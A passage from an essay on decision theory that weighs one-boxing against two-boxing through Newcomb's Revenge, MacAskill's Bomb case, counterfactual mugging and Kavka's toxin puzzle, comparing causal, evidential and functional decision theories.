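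3. So one-boxing is more rational than two-boxing.

Two-boxers accept the first premise and reject the second. Lewis replies that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational before he chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis would rather say "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational act causes the reward.

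Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor is looking for one-boxing, not irrationality. Greene thinks that people who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational choosers end up poorer here, without blaming the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. They seem to be right about the wording, but Lewis can drop the word "irrational" and say that the predictor gives the million to one-boxers, and that this leaves open whether they choose well.

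Lewis wanted one-boxers to admit that a predictor could also enrich people who are irrational by *their* standards. He imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people it expects to do whatever EDT counts as irrational. But once the predictor has convincingly announced that it rewards an act, doing it becomes very good news, so EDT recommends it. The story therefore contradicts itself, because the same act would have to be both rational and irrational by EDT's standard. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the dispute was a "standoff".

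Transparent boxes change this for evidentialists. Greene notes that both Carl and Eve tend to end up poor when they can see into the boxes, so Fiona could ask either of them why they aren't rich. Eve would have to give Lewis's answer, that there was no million for her to take.

Newcomb's Revenge puts Fiona in the same position. Lewis's story failed because the predictor rewarded an act in the problem the chooser was facing, whereas Schwarz's demon rewards an act in a different problem, so its announcement doesn't make either of Fiona's options more attractive. She can know about the demon, expect an empty box, and still think she is right to one-box in Newcomb's problem. She then has to agree with Lewis that a predictor can make people rich for being disposed to choose wrongly.

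If "a way of choosing" in the second premise includes what someone would do in other problems, Newcomb's Revenge supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem just as strongly as Newcomb's problem supports one-boxing. To avoid this, the one-boxer has to restrict the premise to what people do in the problem that makes them rich. But everyone does the same thing in Newcomb's Revenge, so the restricted premise implies nothing there about who is more rational.

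### What riches are evidence for

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) examines the taunt through a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Both have played a game show where the small box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000, and Erica thinks this shows that Chloe chose badly.

Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round with two transparent cups. The right cup always held $10. The left cup held $100 if the predictor expected the player to leave the $10 behind, and nothing otherwise. Erica and Chloe both found the left cup empty. Another player, Fred, found $100 in his and left the $10. Fred did better than Erica in that round, but she doesn't think he was more rational. She says he faced a different choice because he had different evidence. She would compare only people with the same options,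 evidence and aims.

The cups are a small transparent Newcomb problem, so Erica's condition rules out the taunt in the case where Fiona needs it. Fiona has to compare everyone who enters the game, regardless of what they later see.

Chloe then asks why the comparison should equalise evidence but not opportunities. One-boxers find the million nine times in ten and two-boxers once in ten, so of course one-boxers end up richer. She proposes comparing how each would do given the same mix of full and empty boxes. Her test runs into trouble in a game with two doors, where the predictor is right 80% of the time and puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player not to open. A player who always opens the same door averages $20 and would have averaged $80 by opening the other, so by Chloe's test opening either door is irrational.

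She ends up with a different proposal, which separates the wealth the world provides from the wealth a choice adds. She takes the run of games that someone who performs act A can expect to face, and defines the loss of A as

loss(A) = (average winnings from the alternative in that run) − (average winnings from A in that run)

Of two options, the rational one has the smaller loss. One-boxing loses $10,000 a game, while two-boxing gains $10,000, so two-boxing is rational. Each door loses $60, so the player may open either.

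In Newcomb's Revenge, everyone adds $1,000 by taking the small box, and the demon provides the rest. So on Chloe's proposal, neither the two-boxers' extra million here nor the one-boxers' million in Newcomb's problem is a sign of rationality. She can treat the two cases alike, but someone who relies on the taunt can't.

Gallow has Erica object to Chloe's proposal with another game. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expects the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than they would have got from Y. People who take Y average $20, which is $70 less than the $90 they would have averaged from X. So Chloe recommends X, although she expects to end up with half as much money. Erica calls this silly. Chloe asks why, if Erica is so smart, she lost so much money by taking Y, and accepts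 that rational people can predictably end up poorer.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a more general reason to distrust the taunt. Suppose a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. We would all be better off as fools, but that wouldn't make foolish decisions reasonable. Chappell thinks this undermines Yudkowsky's method of finding the agents who leave with the most money and inferring from them what is reasonable.

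Yudkowsky had also proposed that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice. In his example, Rachel, a two-boxer, seems to envy Irene, a one-boxer, only for her choice. Chappell thinks Rachel instead wishes that she had had Irene's disposition, so that the predictor would have filled the box, and that she had then surprised everyone by taking both boxes.

In Newcomb's Revenge, Irene envies Rachel instead of the other way around. Both take both boxes, but Irene leaves with $1,000 and Rachel with $1,001,000. Since they made the same choice here, Irene envies what Rachel would have done in another problem. If that sort of envy is a sign of bad decision-making, it counts against Irene here just as it counted against Rachel before.

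A commenter on Chappell's essay objected that the torturing demon punishes a way of thinking rather than an act. TDT and UDT, the commenter said, are meant for situations where only what you would do matters, not why. This is a good reply to Chappell's example, but it doesn't work against Schwarz's demon, who responds to what people would do.

Some critics think decision theory shouldn't evaluate dispositions at all. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, and that which dispositions to have is a separate question. One reader called this "tendentious" because it wins the argument by definition. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends a version of FDT but is more neutral on this question, and doesn't treat the word "rational" as settling whether to judge acts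 or policies.

Greene gives a positive reason for judging more than acts. He compares decision theorists to researchers testing a drug, who must decide what to vary. He would vary the decision theories people follow, starting before the prediction. This favours one-boxing, as does assigning people rules at random. Greene prefers this to varying acts because it would be odd if being rational held back someone with accurate beliefs, enough time to think and average luck.

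But researchers also have to decide which problems to test theories on. Greene suspects that no theory does best on every suitable problem. If the test includes Newcomb's Revenge more often than Newcomb's problem, a theory that recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem will do better. One-boxers therefore need a reason to leave Newcomb's Revenge out.

### Whether Newcomb's Revenge is fair

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a test of fairness. A fair problem may reward or punish people for their predicted acts, but not for the procedure that produces those acts. They imagine a rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make followers of this rule rich by rewarding only them, but that would not show that the rule is good. Newcomb's predictor is different because it rewards people it predicts will one-box, regardless of how or why they do so.

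Newcomb's Revenge passes this part of the test because the demon gives the million to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, whether she follows CDT or has never heard of decision theory. The problem also passes a similar test of Greene's, which excludes a problem only if its rewards essentially depend on which theory someone follows.

But Yudkowsky and Soares also require that the outcome of a fair problem depend only on what the agent does "in the dilemma at hand". They mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, but set the case aside, arguing that no decision theory is safe if one problem can punish people for behaving rationally in another. So Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by their full definition.

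Schwarz doesn't see why Newcomb's Revenge should be any less fair than the original problem. Its demon favours people disposed to two-box, just as the original demon favours people disposed to one-box. In his earlier commentary, Schwarz called the only reading of the fairness condition that favours FDT "tailored to FDT". He objected that in Newcomb's problem, too, the outcome depends on something outside the chooser's control, the contents of the big box.

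In Newcomb's problem, however, someone who predictably one-boxes when she gets to the boxes can expect the million, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge no way of choosing between the boxes in front of her would help. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, an online essay that presents the same case under the name "Inverse Newcomb's Problem", said that the predictor might as well scan her brain, hand over the money and fly off. It would therefore be a mistake to judge how well people make decisions by how much they win in Newcomb's Revenge.

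What "the dilemma at hand" includes is harder to say when both boxes are transparent. Suppose Carl finds the big box empty, takes the thousand and leaves. Fiona would have done the same with an empty box. Carl is poor because of what he would have done with a full box, which he never saw. To him, this looks a lot like Newcomb's Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that seeing a full box and seeing an empty one are parts of the same game, with one set of rules, whereas Schwarz's demon adds a second game. That is a natural way to count problems, but Carl will treat the situation he is actually in as the whole problem, and so will find the transparent version unfair too.

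*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an essay defending FDT, raises a different objection, that Newcomb's Revenge relies on deception. Suppose the demon simulates Fiona to find out what she would do in Newcomb's problem. If the simulated Fiona knew she was part of Newcomb's Revenge, she would take both boxes, and the real Fiona would collect $1,001,000. The demon can keep the million from her only by making the simulation believe it is facing Newcomb's problem. The essay argues that once we allow such deception, we can make any theory win. In its mirror case, Newcomb's Apology, the predictor runs the same simulation but fills the box if the simulated chooser one-boxes. Fiona can then take both real boxes and leave with $1,001,000, while Carl gets $1,000.

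The mirror case shows that Newcomb's Revenge can't prove CDT better overall, but Schwarz was arguing only that it isn't clear which disposition does better. Deception is also a doubtful reason for excluding the case. The real Fiona knows which problem she is in. And a ban on deceived simulations would also exclude the transparent problem if its predictor uses simulations, because the predictor has to show the simulated Carl a full box that the real Carl will almost certainly never see.

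Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In their own counterexample, someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses, although the outcome depends only on what players do in the game. They would instead compare her result with Carl's result in a game that uses a copy of Carl, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

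The condition about the dilemma at hand seems reasonable enough for Newcomb's Revenge. Under that condition, the case is no evidence that Fiona mishandles Newcomb's problem. But the condition doesn't protect the broader claim that people like Fiona end up richer, because that depends on which predictors they meet.

### How common the demon would have to be

Suppose a chooser will meet either the standard transparent problem or the version of Newcomb's Revenge based on it, and that neither predictor makes mistakes. Let *f* be the chance that she meets Newcomb's Revenge. Being a one-boxer gains her M − K, or $999,000, in the transparent problem and costs her M, or $1,000,000, in Newcomb's Revenge. So the disposition pays if

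(1 − *f*)(M − K) > *f*M

which means that *f* must be less than (M − K)/(2M − K), or about 49.97%. Someone who meets each problem once is just past that point. As the essay on the inverse problem calculates, a one-boxer gets $1,001,000 in total and a two-boxer $1,002,000.

The formula is the same as the earlier one for the predictor's accuracy, because not knowing which predictor she will meet affects her winnings in the same way as meeting a single predictor who is right with probability 1 − *f*. If the two kinds of demon are equally common, it is like meeting a predictor who tosses a coin.

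The size of the prizes matters as much as how often the agent meets each predictor. If one meeting in a thousand is with Schwarz's demon, a one-boxer averages about $997,000 more per meeting than a two-boxer. The demon would have to offer about $998 million to cancel that advantage. In a discussion below *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, one contributor pairs a Newcomb problem that has prizes of $1 and $1,000 with a version of Newcomb's Revenge that has prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. A follower of FDT who thought she might be in either would two-box in the small problem to avoid losing the billion in the large one. FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which other problems are possible, and most discussions assume there are none.

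Schwarz thinks both demons are equally far-fetched and asks who knows which we are more likely to face. If the chances were equal, two-boxers would average $500 more per meeting, but even a slight reason to think Newcomb's predictor is the more likely one would put one-boxers ahead.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that we do know. Like Topper, the reader thinks we meet Newcomb's predictor all the time, whenever people judge our character before trusting us, whereas vengeful demons are rare. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives the example of an employer who hires people only if she expects them not to slack off. Schwarz's demon has some everyday counterparts too, such as a gang that wants recruits who would betray a friend, or a swindler who avoids people likely to break a bad bargain. But these are probably much rarer than employers and lenders, and far less than half of the total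 when weighted by what is at stake.

Schwarz answered that real people care about each other, their integrity and reputation, and doing the right thing, as well as money. Someone like that will work hard for an employer who trusts her, even if she follows CDT. In his earlier commentary he had said that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still take both boxes, but he thinks it would practically never face that choice.

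The rewards of being trustworthy therefore support one-boxing less than they seem to. An employer cares whether an applicant will do the work, not whether she would leave $1,000 in a box when taking it would hurt nobody. Someone could be completely reliable with other people and still take both boxes, just as she could pay the driver but refuse to shred the money. Her trustworthiness counts in favour of one-boxing only if she couldn't become a two-boxer without also becoming someone who lets people down.

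## Bomb: keeping to the policy at the cost of one's life

Someone who leaves the small box behind gives up a thousand dollars and goes home with a million. MacAskill's essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case he calls Bomb, in which a follower of FDT keeps to her policy and dies.

The chooser must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb that will go off if she takes that box, burning her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would choose. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and nothing there if it predicted Left. It is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. It left her a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

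She is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows she will never meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted. So she can't be taking Left to protect her reputation or to do better in a later game.

Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, pay the $100. Fiona, who follows FDT, takes Left even though she can see the bomb. She reasons that if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so the predictor would not have placed the bomb and she would save $100.

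### What the predictor forecasts

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees in Left, and Wei Dai points out that UDT's recommendation depends on it. If the simulation sees an empty box, it will take Left, as anyone would. If the real chooser then finds a bomb, the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. Her response to seeing a bomb didn't affect the prediction, so UDT recommends Right. It recommends Left only if the simulation sees a bomb too.

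If the predictor always leaves a true note, a contrarian can read it and take the other box, making the predictor wrong about her every time. A commenter on the blogger Heighn's 2025 essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* concludes that a predictor this accurate can almost never leave a true note for everyone who might play.

Elias Schmied repairs the case in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). He drops the note, makes both boxes transparent, and has the predictor forecast what the chooser would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*. This rule is the counterpart of the standard filling rule for the two boxes, and it removes both problems. The discussion below uses his rule but keeps the $100, which he replaces with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

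### The price in advance

Before the predictor acts, the chooser can compare two policies for the case where she sees a bomb. If Left is empty, she takes it for free under either policy. Let *L* be the value of her life to her in dollars.

- **Take Right.** The predictor almost always foresees this and plants the bomb, so she pays $100.
- **Take Left.** The predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she pays nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁴ it errs and she dies, which is an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × *L*.

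Taking Left is the better policy if 10⁻²⁴ × *L* is less than $100, which is true unless she values her life above about $10²⁶. If someone with this policy had played once a second since the Big Bang, the chance that she had ever encountered the bomb would be about one in 2.3 million. A chooser who would accept no risk of death for any sum should take Right, but she should also refuse to cross a quiet road to pick up $100, which also carries some risk of death.

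With the transparent boxes, one-boxing was the better policy even if the predictor was right only a little over half the time, but a policy of taking Left needs a far more accurate predictor. Suppose the chooser values her life at $10 million, meaning that $100 is the least she would accept to run a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Then taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 times. If the predictor were right 99% of the time, taking Left would cost her $100,000 on average and taking Right would cost $99, so Fiona would pay the $100 like everyone else.

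A real person should also consider that the story about the predictor might be false. Suppose that, before looking, she assigns probability *h* to Left containing a bomb whatever she would do. A policy of taking Left then adds an expected loss of *h* × *L*, so if she values her life at $10 million, a 1-in-100,000 chance that the story is false is enough to favour Right. It's hard to see how anyone could be more certain than that about a dead predictor's record, so FDT would almost certainly never recommend that a real person take the bomb. MacAskill's chooser, however, is certain of the set-up, and MacAskill can fairly ask what FDT recommends to her.

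### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill objects that Fiona violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that a chooser who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the most utility. She has nothing to average over, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to choose. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle.

Fiona violates the principle in the transparent Newcomb problem too:

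| What Fiona sees | What she gets by following FDT | What the other act would get her |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb in Left | Death | A loss of $100 |
| Two full boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Guaranteed Payoffs makes no exception for small losses, so anyone who accepts it has to take both boxes. A one-boxer who is appalled by Bomb therefore can't use it to explain what is wrong with taking Left.

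One might object that the principle never applies, because a careful reasoner is never completely certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill answers that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that he could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

Demski's more fundamental objection is that the two sides disagree about what it is to maximise utility. He thinks we should judge an option by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the chooser has observed anything. By that standard, Carl and Eve are the ones who fail in Bomb. He adds that this argument doesn't require impossible suppositions about what a function might have returned. One can draw Bomb as a one-player game, with a branch for each thing the predictor might do, and taking Left is then part of the best overall strategy. Carl's choice comes from the extra requirement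 that a strategy also be best from each later point in the game.

MacAskill had already objected to this standard. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but I have since tried both and found that I prefer hummus. If I judge by my earlier probabilities, he says, I should order avocado. Demski replies that a policy can make my order depend on what I discover. Even by my earlier probabilities, the best policy was "Eat whichever I turn out to like", and following it now means ordering hummus. His answer works because nobody decides what goes in the sandwich based on what I would order. Judging by policy differs from judging by act only when something in the problem depends on the policy.

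So Demski has a consistent standard, and Fiona meets it. He is less convincing when he compares the critics to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. That gambler can no longer avoid the loss. Fiona is more like a gambler who has lost but can still refuse to pay, because she can take the safe box in front of her and can afford the $100 it costs.

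FDT's defenders have an example of this kind. A good predictor offers the chooser a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. The loser can then pay or back out, and the predictor pays only if it expects that she would have paid had she lost. If she loses, Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should back out, since paying would only make her a dollar poorer. But the predictor can foresee this, so it never pays her when she wins, and she makes nothing from the game. A chooser who pays when she loses makes 50 cents a game on average.

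This is a real objection to Guaranteed Payoffs, and it makes it harder to claim that no sensible person could reject the principle. MacAskill can accept the objection, since he could agree that she should bind herself before the toss to pay, if she can. Most people also feel that they owe the money on a lost bet, much as they feel they owe the driver who saved them. Someone could reject the principle when a dollar is at stake without concluding that she should ever burn to death to keep to a policy.

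### A mistake that almost never happens

In an earlier essay, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn defends taking Left by arguing that someone who would take it virtually never finds a bomb there. Heighn quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it. The passengers made a reasonable decision given what they knew and were unlucky.

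The passengers were reasonable, but they boarded without knowing that the plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is like a passenger who sees that the plane is on fire before she boards. Her policy of boarding may have been excellent, but she can still ask whether to board this plane.

Demski would reply that Fiona has to consider how she came to be there. He thinks a decision problem should come with a reliable procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under the whole procedure. With the transparent boxes, the procedure usually puts Fiona in front of two full boxes. With Bomb, an experimenter who wanted to show her a bomb would have to wait about a trillion trillion trials.

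That's a sensible way to test policies, and it explains why Bomb shouldn't worry anyone choosing a policy. But a theory's answer to a case isn't correct just because the case is rare. If FDT is a theory of what to do in every situation, it covers this one. Another commenter on Heighn's essay goes further and argues that the described situation need not be real. The predictor evaluates the chooser's procedure on the sight of a bomb, so the procedure has an output for that sight whether or not there is ever a bomb. This is true, and it explains how Fiona can have a policy for a situation she will never be in, but it doesn't help her once MacAskill adds that she is in it.

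### If she might be the simulation

In a later essay, Heighn denies that she can know she is in it. If the simulation also sees a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one, so she doesn't know that taking Left will kill her. Heighn compares her to someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on a coin toss. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. That person should take the box, which is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because she doesn't know how it landed.

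A commenter replied with a version in which the predictor carefully analyses Fiona's brain instead of simulating her. Fiona still takes Left, but she no longer has any particular reason to think she is a simulation. Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the 2026 essay against FDT discussed earlier, makes a similar point by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious.

The comparison with the rooms also fails for someone who cares only about herself. The person in the heads room keeps the $10,000, but the simulation gets nothing because it ends as soon as it has chosen. Dai therefore thinks a selfish chooser should take Right, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and taking Left will kill her if she is real.

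Dai explained that UDT can't give her this advice because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so its followers have to care about their copies as much as themselves. He doesn't think this matters much for designing an AI, which needn't have selfish values, but humans plausibly have them. Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said that if she hasn't done so, she could reasonably choose Right, and he wasn't sure how to answer her.

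Such selfishness also defeats the simulation argument in Newcomb's original problem, as Neal accepted. In Joe Carlsmith's example from *Can you control the past?* (2021), a causalist thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and is 99% sure that both versions of her will two-box. If each version cares only about itself, one-boxing has an expected value of $5,000 for her and two-boxing $5,500. Carlsmith still one-boxes, for reasons that don't depend on the possibility that he is a simulation.

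Even a causalist who does care about the real chooser has less reason to take Left than she had to leave the small box. Let *s* be her probability, on seeing the bomb, that she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left saves the real chooser $100. If she isn't, it kills her. So she should take Left only if

*s* × $100 > (1 − *s*) × *L*

If her life is worth $10 million to her, *s* has to be above 99.999%, whereas with the transparent boxes it only had to be above 0.1%.

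Her choice also depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to take Right, the simulation probably took Right too, so there is a bomb in front of both of them and she might well be the real one, and she takes Right. If she expects to take Left, the real box is almost certainly empty, so anyone who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation, and she takes Left. Either way, she does what she expected to do, whereas with two full boxes the simulation argument led her to one-box whatever she expected. So a causalist who thinks she might be the simulation has no clear reason to follow Fiona's policy in Bomb.

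### Ransomware and a severed leg

The proponent of pragmatic FDT defends Fiona by comparing Bomb to extortion. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the criminal also loses, because the attack took effort and might attract the police. The criminal therefore attacks only companies they expect to pay. Paying the ransom corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left. The criminal almost never attacks a company that would refuse, but once in a trillion trillion times they misjudge such a company, and it loses everything.

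The comparison gives the predictor an understandable motive and makes Fiona's policy look familiar. Many people admire those who refuse to pay ransoms. But a real company that refuses usually expects to face other criminals, who will hear that it refused. MacAskill removed this reason for refusing when he made his chooser the last person in the universe. If the company in the ransomware case will also never face another threat, and nobody will ever know what it did, it is much less clear why it should lose all its data to save $100. The islander in Parfit's story, who dies rather than give up a coconut, is in much the same position.

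The blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor that puts everyone in the world into a deep sleep. It wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their legs, painfully and for no further benefit, thirty years after waking. It is right 99.9% of the time. Fiona has been awake for thirty years. Under FDT, she should now cut off her leg if being awake is worth more to her than the leg. Defenders of FDT object to the words "for no benefit", because people who would do it are far more likely to be woken. The blogger replies that Fiona is already awake, so cutting off her leg now gains her nothing.

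The leg case is worse for FDT than Bomb in one way, because Fiona can't say it almost never happens. Nearly everyone with her policy wakes up and, thirty years later, has to cut off a leg. But she has also had thirty years of life she would otherwise have missed, whereas in Bomb she gets nothing for dying.

MacAskill suggests another explanation for the appeal of Fiona's policy. Under what he calls global CDT, one can evaluate anything by its effects, including acts, dispositions and rules. The best disposition to have before the predictor acts may be to take Left, while the best act on seeing the bomb is to take Right. A reader of Schmied compared this to the familiar point in ethics that the best rule to follow may sometimes require an act that isn't the best available.

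Schmied proposes that FDT's supporters could let their critics keep the word "rational" for acts, while still committing in advance to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, even if that meant taking Left. Dai objected to giving up the word so soon, since there may be a better account of rationality under which people never have to force their future selves to be irrational. Nobody has yet produced an account of that kind that makes taking the bomb easy to accept.

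### Counterfactual mugging

Paying for nothing is easier to think about when the price is only $100, as in counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss case on which TDT and UDT disagree. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The coin has landed tails, so the predictor asks the chooser for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the chooser $10,000, but only if it expected the chooser to pay on tails. Paying now will get the chooser nothing.

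Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed, so she never had the chance to bind herself, and she will not meet the predictor again. He even supposes that the coin was bound to land tails in nearly every possible version of events, so she can't take comfort in having many luckier copies elsewhere. Fiona still pays because she leaves how the coin landed out of her hypotheticals, while Carl and Eve keep their money.

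One commenter defended paying the $100 by imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor would then tell her that she would have got $10,000 if she had been the sort of person who pays, and she would certainly wish that she had been. But that is a reason to want the policy before the toss. Someone who knows that the coin landed tails can accept that reason and still keep her $100.

Another commenter gave a more ordinary version of the case. While she is out, a friend spends $100 on a lottery ticket for her. Only two tickets are left, and one of them will win $10,000. Her ticket loses, and he asks her for the $100. Most people would probably pay him. But he spent his own money for her sake, and she will want to stay friends with him, so she has reasons to pay that she doesn't have in Nesov's case.

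The reference page on the mugging at LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, describes a symmetrical version. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it expects that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, and someone who never pays gains nothing. This makes a strong case for a policy of paying in the symmetrical version. Some people also take it to show that we should care about what would have happened had the coin landed the other way, but in Nesov's original case the person who pays gets nothing back.

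### Paying after a benefit and paying without one

We can compare what Fiona gets in each case with what she would probably have got if she had had the opposite policy:

| Where she is | What she ends up with | What the opposite policy would probably have got her |
|---|---|---|
| In front of two full boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| In town, after the driver's rescue | Her life, less $1,000 | Death in the desert |
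| Awake for thirty years | Her life, less a leg | Never waking |
| Asked for $100 after tails | A loss of $100 | No loss |
| In front of the bomb | Death | A loss of $100 |

In the first three rows, the person who makes the sacrifice is already better off because of her policy. In the last two, her policy has brought her nothing, and she would be better off if she had never had it. Under the standard filling rule, she has to give up the thousand dollars only if the million is there, whereas in Bomb she has to give up her life only if the predictor has made a mistake and the policy has failed to protect her.

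Demski makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, ignoring what one has observed benefits the person choosing. In mixed-upside cases, it benefits other possible versions of her, which she no longer believes exist. LessWrong's page classifies the mugging as mixed-upside, and Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside. Demski thinks one could build a theory for the all-upside cases alone. He suspects they will be easier to treat objectively, because the gains in mixed-upside cases depend entirely on one's earlier probabilities.

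TDT divides the cases differently. Its follower keeps her $100 in the mugging because the coin doesn't depend on her algorithm, but she would presumably still take Left because the bomb does depend on it, as the million does.

None of this will persuade Carl to leave the small box. He can reply that the million is already his, and that whether he has it because of his policy doesn't affect what he should do next. But the contrast matters to a one-boxer who wants to reject Fiona's advice in Bomb. She could keep to a policy only when doing so leaves her better off than she would have been without the policy, which is close to Gauthier's condition on commitments. She would leave the thousand and pay the driver, but she would refuse the mugger and take Right. Bomb is therefore a much better objection to FDT as a general theory than to one-boxing when both boxes are full.

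Her more cautious rule costs her only $100 in Bomb, where she pays to avoid any risk of burning to death, and $4,950 on average in the mugging. It costs her far more under the empty-box rule, where the predictor fills the big box if it expects her to leave the thousand on finding the big box empty. With a 99% predictor, Fiona averages $990,990 there, because she leaves with nothing only in the one game in a hundred where it errs. The cautious one-boxer would take the thousand if the big box were empty, since leaving it would gain her nothing. The predictor can foresee this, so she usually finds the big box empty and averages $11,000. If she one-boxes because she wants to be the sort of person who ends up rich, she needs to explain why she is willing to lose nearly a million dollars here.

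## The toxin puzzle: whether a human could keep to the policy

Fiona leaves the thousand dollars because, by stipulation, she always does what FDT recommends. A real person who admires her policy might still take both boxes when she sees that they are full, or might never have seriously intended to leave one. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) tells a story that tests whether people can adopt a plan simply because having it would benefit them.

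A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will check whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account hours before the time comes to drink, and the contract lets her change her mind and keep it.

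At first she expects to collect the million and pour the toxin away. But if that is still her plan at midnight, she doesn't intend to drink it. She considers forming the intention tonight and dropping it after midnight, but someone who plans to change her mind intends, at most, to form the intention, not to drink. Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests giving herself a separate reason to drink. She could promise someone who would hold her to it, or sign an agreement to donate everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

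She would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but drinking won't get her the million. Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, based on something the person values about the act or its consequences. She has every reason to *intend* to drink, but when the afternoon comes she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He argues that a person's reasons for acting limit what she can intend, just as her evidence limits what she can believe. He leaves a little room for exceptions, saying that she can't form the intention or would find it extremely difficult.

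The would-be one-boxer is in a similar position. Before the predictor examines her, she has an excellent reason to intend to leave the small box if she sees both full. Once she sees both full, she will have a reason to take it, because it would gain her a thousand dollars. If Kavka is right, she may agree with every argument for the policy and still be unable to adopt it. Mele points out in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992) that most commentators on the toxin puzzle have asked which intentions are rational, although the puzzle also raises hard questions about what intending is.

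The scanner in the toxin puzzle detects an intention at midnight, while the predictor forecasts an act. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and later changed her mind would still get paid, just as the traveller who promises in good faith and then keeps her money still gets her ride. But a good predictor would foresee a similar change of mind about the boxes and leave the big one empty. A one-boxer therefore has to form the intention, keep it after she has seen the million, and be someone whose later conduct the predictor can foresee.

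Fiona could earn the billionaire's million, though she would have to drink the toxin. At midnight she is in effect her own predictor, because she works out what she will do the next afternoon with the same decision function she will use then. If that function returned "don't drink", she would foresee this and have no intention for the scanner to find. If a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, drinking is the better policy when it raises her chance of having the intention at midnight by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the same threshold as for the opaque box. Carl knows he will pour the toxin away, so he can't intend to drink it, and he gets nothing.

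### Binding, resolve and deciding afresh

Philosophers have given several accounts of how someone might keep to a plan that she will later have reason to abandon. In one, she arranges things beforehand so that she has no decision to make when the time comes.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) shows how valuable this can be. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to a woman one by one, faster and faster, so that she answers every offer within an hour. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. But no single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she takes every piece and loses her place in the Garden.

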